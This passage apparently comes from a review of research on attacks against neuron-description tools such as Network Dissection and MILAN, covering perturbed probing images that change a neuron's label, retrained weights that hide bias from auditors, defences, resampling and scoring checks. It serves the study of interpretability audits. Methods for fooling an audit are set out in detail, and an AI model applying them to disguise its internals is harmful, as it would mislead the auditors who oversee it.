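Targeted attacks on MILAN changed at most 40% of descriptions in VGG16 to something close enough to the target. The researchers think this is partly because altering too many images also affects the neuron's response to unrelated concepts. For unit 191, the similarity to "beds" rose with the number of altered images, then fell to a very low value beyond 400. This is hard to reconcile with the successful example that used 800 images, unless the two runs had different settings. An attacker could try several numbers of images and keep the best result.

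### Accuracy and equally strong noise

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect attacks that alter only a small share of MILAN's probing images. Developers also test a network's accuracy on these images, but when the researchers attacked unit 191 with different numbers of altered images, accuracy fell by less than 2% even for the largest perturbation. This is largely because so few images were altered. If 800 of 36,500 images are altered, accuracy falls by at most 2.2 percentage points, even if the network misclassifies every altered image.

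The researchers also compared their attack with Bernoulli noise of the same size, 6/255 or about 0.024, and found the designed changes far more effective for both tools. In conv5_3, Bernoulli noise of 0.02 changed 12.5% of Network Dissection's labels and noise of 0.03 changed 21.7%, whereas designed changes of 6/255 succeeded against 96.1% of the attacked neurons. The comparison slightly favors the designed changes, because each attack was tailored to one neuron, while a single noisy dataset had to disturb all of them. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by the size of the changes, so their direction must matter.

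### Two attempted defences

One possible defence is to withhold the concept outlines. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an online service that accepts users' images but keeps the outlines on its own computers. The attacker can instead use the neuron's active regions from a run on unaltered images, as with MILAN. With these regions, untargeted attacks on Network Dissection changed 5.1% of labels in conv5_3 at 2/255, 23.1% at 4/255 and 46.2% at 6/255. The paper's main text reports more than 60% at 6/255 in the deeper layers, but the appendix table it cites does not support that figure.

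The researchers conclude that secrecy is "not a viable defense". That is fair for the strongest attack, which still changed almost half the labels. But with perturbations of 2/255, secrecy cut the success rate from 70.6% to 5.1%, so an attacker would have to change the images more.

The other defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on altered images designed to mislead it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used projected gradient descent to produce such images. Srivastava and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been through this training with changes of up to 2/255. These are the untargeted success rates against Network Dissection in layer3:

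| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| 4/255 | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| 6/255 | 98.6% | 88.0% |

The training helped most against changes no larger than those used in training, and much less against larger ones. It also does not suit the audit scenario, where the developer is the attacker, because only the developer can choose how to train the network. If an auditor retrained it, the descriptions would be of a different network's neurons.

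Yan and colleagues later proved limits on how far a concept's measured match with a neuron can differ from the true match, given enough probing images. Their proof assumes that the images are drawn independently at random from one distribution. They do not discuss attacks, but deliberately altered images violate this assumption, so the guarantee would not protect the auditor either.

### How far the results reach

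The success rates seem to come from a small sample of neurons. All the percentages for conv5_3 in the main test are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the researchers attacked about 51 of the layer's 512 neurons. For example, 96.1% is 49 out of 51. By the same reasoning, they attacked about 47 neurons in conv4_3 and 44 in conv1_2. The test of the simpler objective appears to have used only 13 neurons in conv5_3, and the test without outlines 39. The paper doesn't give these numbers or explain how the researchers chose the neurons.

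If the 51 neurons are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the untargeted rate at 4/255 runs from about 87% to 99%, which supports the claim that the attack works on most neurons in this layer. The targeted rate of 56.9% at 6/255 is less certain, with an interval from about 43% to 70%. Neither interval would hold if the researchers had, for instance, picked neurons with unusually clear descriptions.

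Each altered dataset was also designed to change only one neuron's description. A biased model might have dozens of neurons that respond to skin colour, and the developer would have to disguise them all with a single set of images. The perturbations for different neurons could interfere with one another, especially where the neurons respond to the same pictures. The paper does not report an attack on several neurons at once, or what happens to the other descriptions in the layer. Colour labels were also relatively hard to change, which is another reason to doubt the skin-colour example, although a neuron that responds to people with a certain skin colour may behave more like an object detector than a colour detector.

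Srivastava and colleagues call their formulation "general and applicable to all" neuron explanation methods, but they tested only two, and neither was CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). CLIP-Dissect does not use masks or IoU. It averages each activation map, so every image has one number per neuron. A model called CLIP scores how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words, and CLIP-Dissect assigns the neuron the word whose scores best match its activations.

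The attack might well work on CLIP-Dissect too. Lowering a neuron's activation on buses and raising it on beds would usually shift its average activation over each image in the same direction. CLIP would probably still recognise the buses and beds, since the attack does not target CLIP. But a change confined to a small bus might hardly affect the average over the whole image.

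## What a changed description shows, and which checks help

Srivastava and colleagues changed the label of unit 191 from "bus" to "bed" without changing the neuron. On the altered images, its active regions overlapped beds better than any other concept, so "bed" correctly describes how the neuron behaved on that dataset. The label misleads only if someone expects the neuron to respond to beds in ordinary photographs.

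People treat a neuron's description as an account of its general behaviour. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good description covers "which inputs cause a high unit activation, and which do not". That is a claim about every image the network might receive, but the tools check it on only one collection of images. The attack exploits the inference from that collection to the neuron's general behaviour.

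Even if an invisible pattern can make the neuron respond to beds, "bus" remains the better description of how it responds to ordinary photographs. Random noise of similar size changed far fewer labels, so such patterns rarely arise by chance. But perhaps the neuron detects some arrangement of pixels that buses usually contain, rather than buses themselves, which matters for a network that will face attackers.

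The same mistake can happen without an attacker. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. An analyst believes that one of its neurons responds to lung opacity, when it responds to markings specific to one hospital. If all the probing X-rays with opacity came from that hospital, both descriptions might fit equally well, and only X-rays from elsewhere could show which was right.

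### Different labels from unaltered images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of images matters. They ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 network trained to recognise scenes, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, and nobody had tampered with either. Of the 123 neurons they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. These are some of their examples:

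| Neuron | Label from Pascal | IoU | Label from ADE20k | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | bus | 0.279 | tent | 0.042 |
| 386 | bus | 0.200 | autobus | 0.067 |
| 435 | airplane | 0.189 | runway | 0.071 |
| 239 | horse | 0.171 | pool table | 0.069 |
| 185 | horse | 0.153 | chair | 0.077 |
| 446 | TV | 0.086 | pool table | 0.193 |

The researchers counted the labels of neurons 386 and 435 as the same or similar. All the scores in the table are above the 0.04 threshold for a detector, so an analyst with only one of the datasets would have had no warning from the threshold.

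Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences arise because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers found a similar problem with TCAV, which represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations. For 32 concepts found in both datasets, the directions learned from one and the other had an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

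A neuron that gets different labels from two datasets may respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this, but found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. That is only weak evidence against the possibility, because IoU penalises rare concepts. Network Dissection always counts the top 0.5% of activations as active. If pool tables cover only 0.01% of a dataset's pixels, "pool table" can score at most about 0.02, even if the neuron responds to every pool table. A neuron that responds to both horses and pool tables could therefore get either label, depending on which is more common in the dataset.

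Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to those used to train it. MILAN already does this when it uses validation images, whereas Broden mixes pictures from several sources. The advice is sensible for predicting how a neuron behaves in normal use, but it creates a difficulty for the auditor in the 2023 scenario, because the developer often has both the most suitable images and a reason to alter them.

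### Repeating the analysis on resampled images

An analyst with only one dataset can still find out how much a label depends on the particular images in it. Yan and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They drew 100 new datasets of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, then ran the description tool on each and counted how often each label appeared. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original images and includes others more than once.

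They tried this on ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows how often a neuron's most common label appeared and how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

| Network | Network Dissection: most common label | Labels for 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: most common label | Labels for 90% of runs |
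|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| Vision transformer | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

For an average ConvNeXt neuron, Network Dissection's most common label appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs. A single run would not have revealed this. The averages do not show whether the competing labels were closely related, like "bus" and "truck", or as different as "horse" and "pool table". The researchers do not explain why the method is so much less stable on ConvNeXt, so good results on one network do not guarantee good results on another.

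These results suggest that some of the labels that changed in the 2023 noise experiment were already unstable. The comparison is loose, partly because resampling removes over a third of the images, a much larger disturbance than weak noise.

Resampling shows when descriptions are nearly tied, which a single run does not. If 55 runs produce "bus" and 45 produce "truck", the analyst can report both. Resampling also takes fairly little extra computation, because the network has to process each image only once. With CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt and about 1,200 candidate concepts, 100 resamples added roughly 30% to the running time, but with 20,000 candidate words, they more than doubled it.

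### What the mathematical guarantees cover

The limit that Yan and colleagues proved on the error in a measured score has a simple formula. Let $s(f,c)$ be the true match between neuron $f$ and concept $c$ over all the images in some population, and $\hat{s}(f,c)$ the match measured on the probing dataset. If the tool uses IoU, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept in the candidate set $C$ satisfies

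$$|\hat{s}(f,c) - s(f,c)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n_c}}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of candidate concepts, and $n_c$ is the number of images on which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. Other images do not affect the IoU. $|C|$ matters because a tool that tries more concepts is more likely to find one that scores well by luck.

With 1,198 candidate concepts and 95% confidence, the error limit is about 0.10 for 500 relevant images and 0.05 for 2,200. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 54,000 relevant images. Since the IoU of "bus" for unit 191 was only 0.15, an error of 0.10 would leave its true score very uncertain. The winning concept's true score can also be lower than the best candidate's by up to twice the limit.

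The formula gives a worst-case limit, so actual errors are usually smaller. It treats each image as one observation, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels. Using the number of pixels would make the limit look much tighter, but neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the number of images is safer to use.

The other guarantee covers a list of candidate descriptions rather than only the winner. The analyst lists the most common labels from the resampled runs until together they account for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. If the correct concept is missing from this list, it was the top label in at most five runs, which is very unlikely if each run has a high chance of finding it. Yan and colleagues use each run's chance of finding the correct concept to calculate a minimum probability that the list contains it.

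The calculation requires the correct concept to be among the candidates and its true score to exceed every other concept's by a known margin, but in practice nobody knows this margin. When two concepts are nearly tied, the margin is tiny and the guarantee is very weak, although these are the cases where an analyst most needs a list. The list is still useful for showing which labels have similar scores, even without a reliable probability.

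Both guarantees also depend on random sampling from the right population, which can be a problem even without tampering. Large samples from ADE20k and Pascal could each give accurate scores for images like those in their own dataset and still lead to different labels. The guarantees account only for chance error in sampling, so they cannot show whether the analyst chose the right population.

Resampling would probably not expose deliberately altered images either. The attack that changed a description from "bus" to "bed" altered 4% of the images, and almost every resample would contain a similar share. If "bed" scored clearly highest on the full dataset, it would also score highest in most resamples, and the auditor would see a stable label. This is an inference from how resampling works, since Yan and colleagues did not test the method on poisoned data.

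### Checking a description on other images

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on images that the tool did not use to produce it, which gives a fairer score. A tool that picks the best of a thousand concepts will tend to pick one that happened to do well on the images it used, so the concept's score on those images is too high.

The new images can reveal tampering only if they come from someone other than the developer. If the auditor set aside half of the developer's images for checking, both halves would contain altered pictures. Checking a description requires far fewer images than producing one, so an auditor who doubts that unit 191 responds to beds could collect a few hundred ordinary photographs of beds and see whether the neuron becomes active. If it mostly does not, the label is wrong for ordinary images. The auditor would still not know the right label, but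 would have good reason to distrust the developer's images.

Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest confirming descriptions on several datasets. They cite earlier research on BERT, in which neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset appeared to do something completely different on another. They think this happened partly because the researchers had looked only at the inputs with the highest activations. If a neuron gets different labels on two datasets, the analyst can score both labels on both datasets. A neuron that responds to horses and pool tables may need a description that mentions both.

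The result of such a check also depends on how the description is scored. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron and gave each two simple tests. In one test they took a correct concept and randomly removed half of its labels, as if the description were too narrow. In the other they added labels to random inputs until the concept had twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often five of the measures did so, averaged over neurons in vision and language models.

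| Measure | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Recall, here the share of highly activating inputs that fit the description, cannot show that a description is too broad. This seriously weakens a common kind of evaluation in which researchers show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the description fits them.

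Accuracy fails mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 images show a bus, and a neuron responds to exactly those ten. Wrongly labeling ten more images as buses lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the label and the neuron still agree on nearly all the images without buses. The same errors lower IoU from 1 to 0.5.

The researchers also tested how well the measures scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a network's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation may do better than IoU because it uses the strength of each activation, while IoU only distinguishes active from inactive. These neurons may not be typical of those in earlier layers, so the ranking of the measures is less certain than the test failures.

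A measure that passes both tests can still give a high score to a manipulated description. The tests damage the labels and leave the neuron's activations alone, but the 2023 attack altered pixels, which changed the activations while the labelled outlines of buses and beds remained correct. Network Dissection uses IoU, which passes both tests, and it still gave "bed" a score of 0.17. A good measure shows how well a description fits the images at hand, so the auditor still needs unaltered images.

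### Altered weights and language models

Even when the test images are trustworthy, a neuron's description can mislead if the developer has altered the network itself. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet to change which images most strongly activated the neurons in its last convolutional layer, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In one version, goldfish appeared among the top images of many unrelated neurons. They also made neurons look less biased by gender, although the network's predictions remained about as biased as before. Synthetic images, generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, barely changed in the tests with replaced top images. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, targeted these synthetic images instead. They altered one model so that the synthetic image for assault rifles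 showed a penguin, and another so that the image for a wolf spider neuron resembled a Dalmatian. None of the 100 test photographs that most strongly activated the rifle detector showed that kind of penguin, and for the spider neuron, only the single strongest showed a Dalmatian. Looking at many strongly activating images, as Bareeva and colleagues suggest, would therefore have revealed the original concept in both cases. Comparing real and synthetic images could expose either kind of attack, though perhaps not one designed to change both.

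Descriptions of what happens inside language models have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the strongest features that a sparse autoencoder found in a text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found similar instability in five families of language models. The studies differ on how much the underlying model also changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model's activations still showed a text's general topic or tone almost as reliably after deliberate one-word changes. Ladner and Althoff found that minor rewording changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, so they attribute some of the instability to the model itself. These findings are compatible, because a small change may leave the topic intact and still alter the predicted next word.
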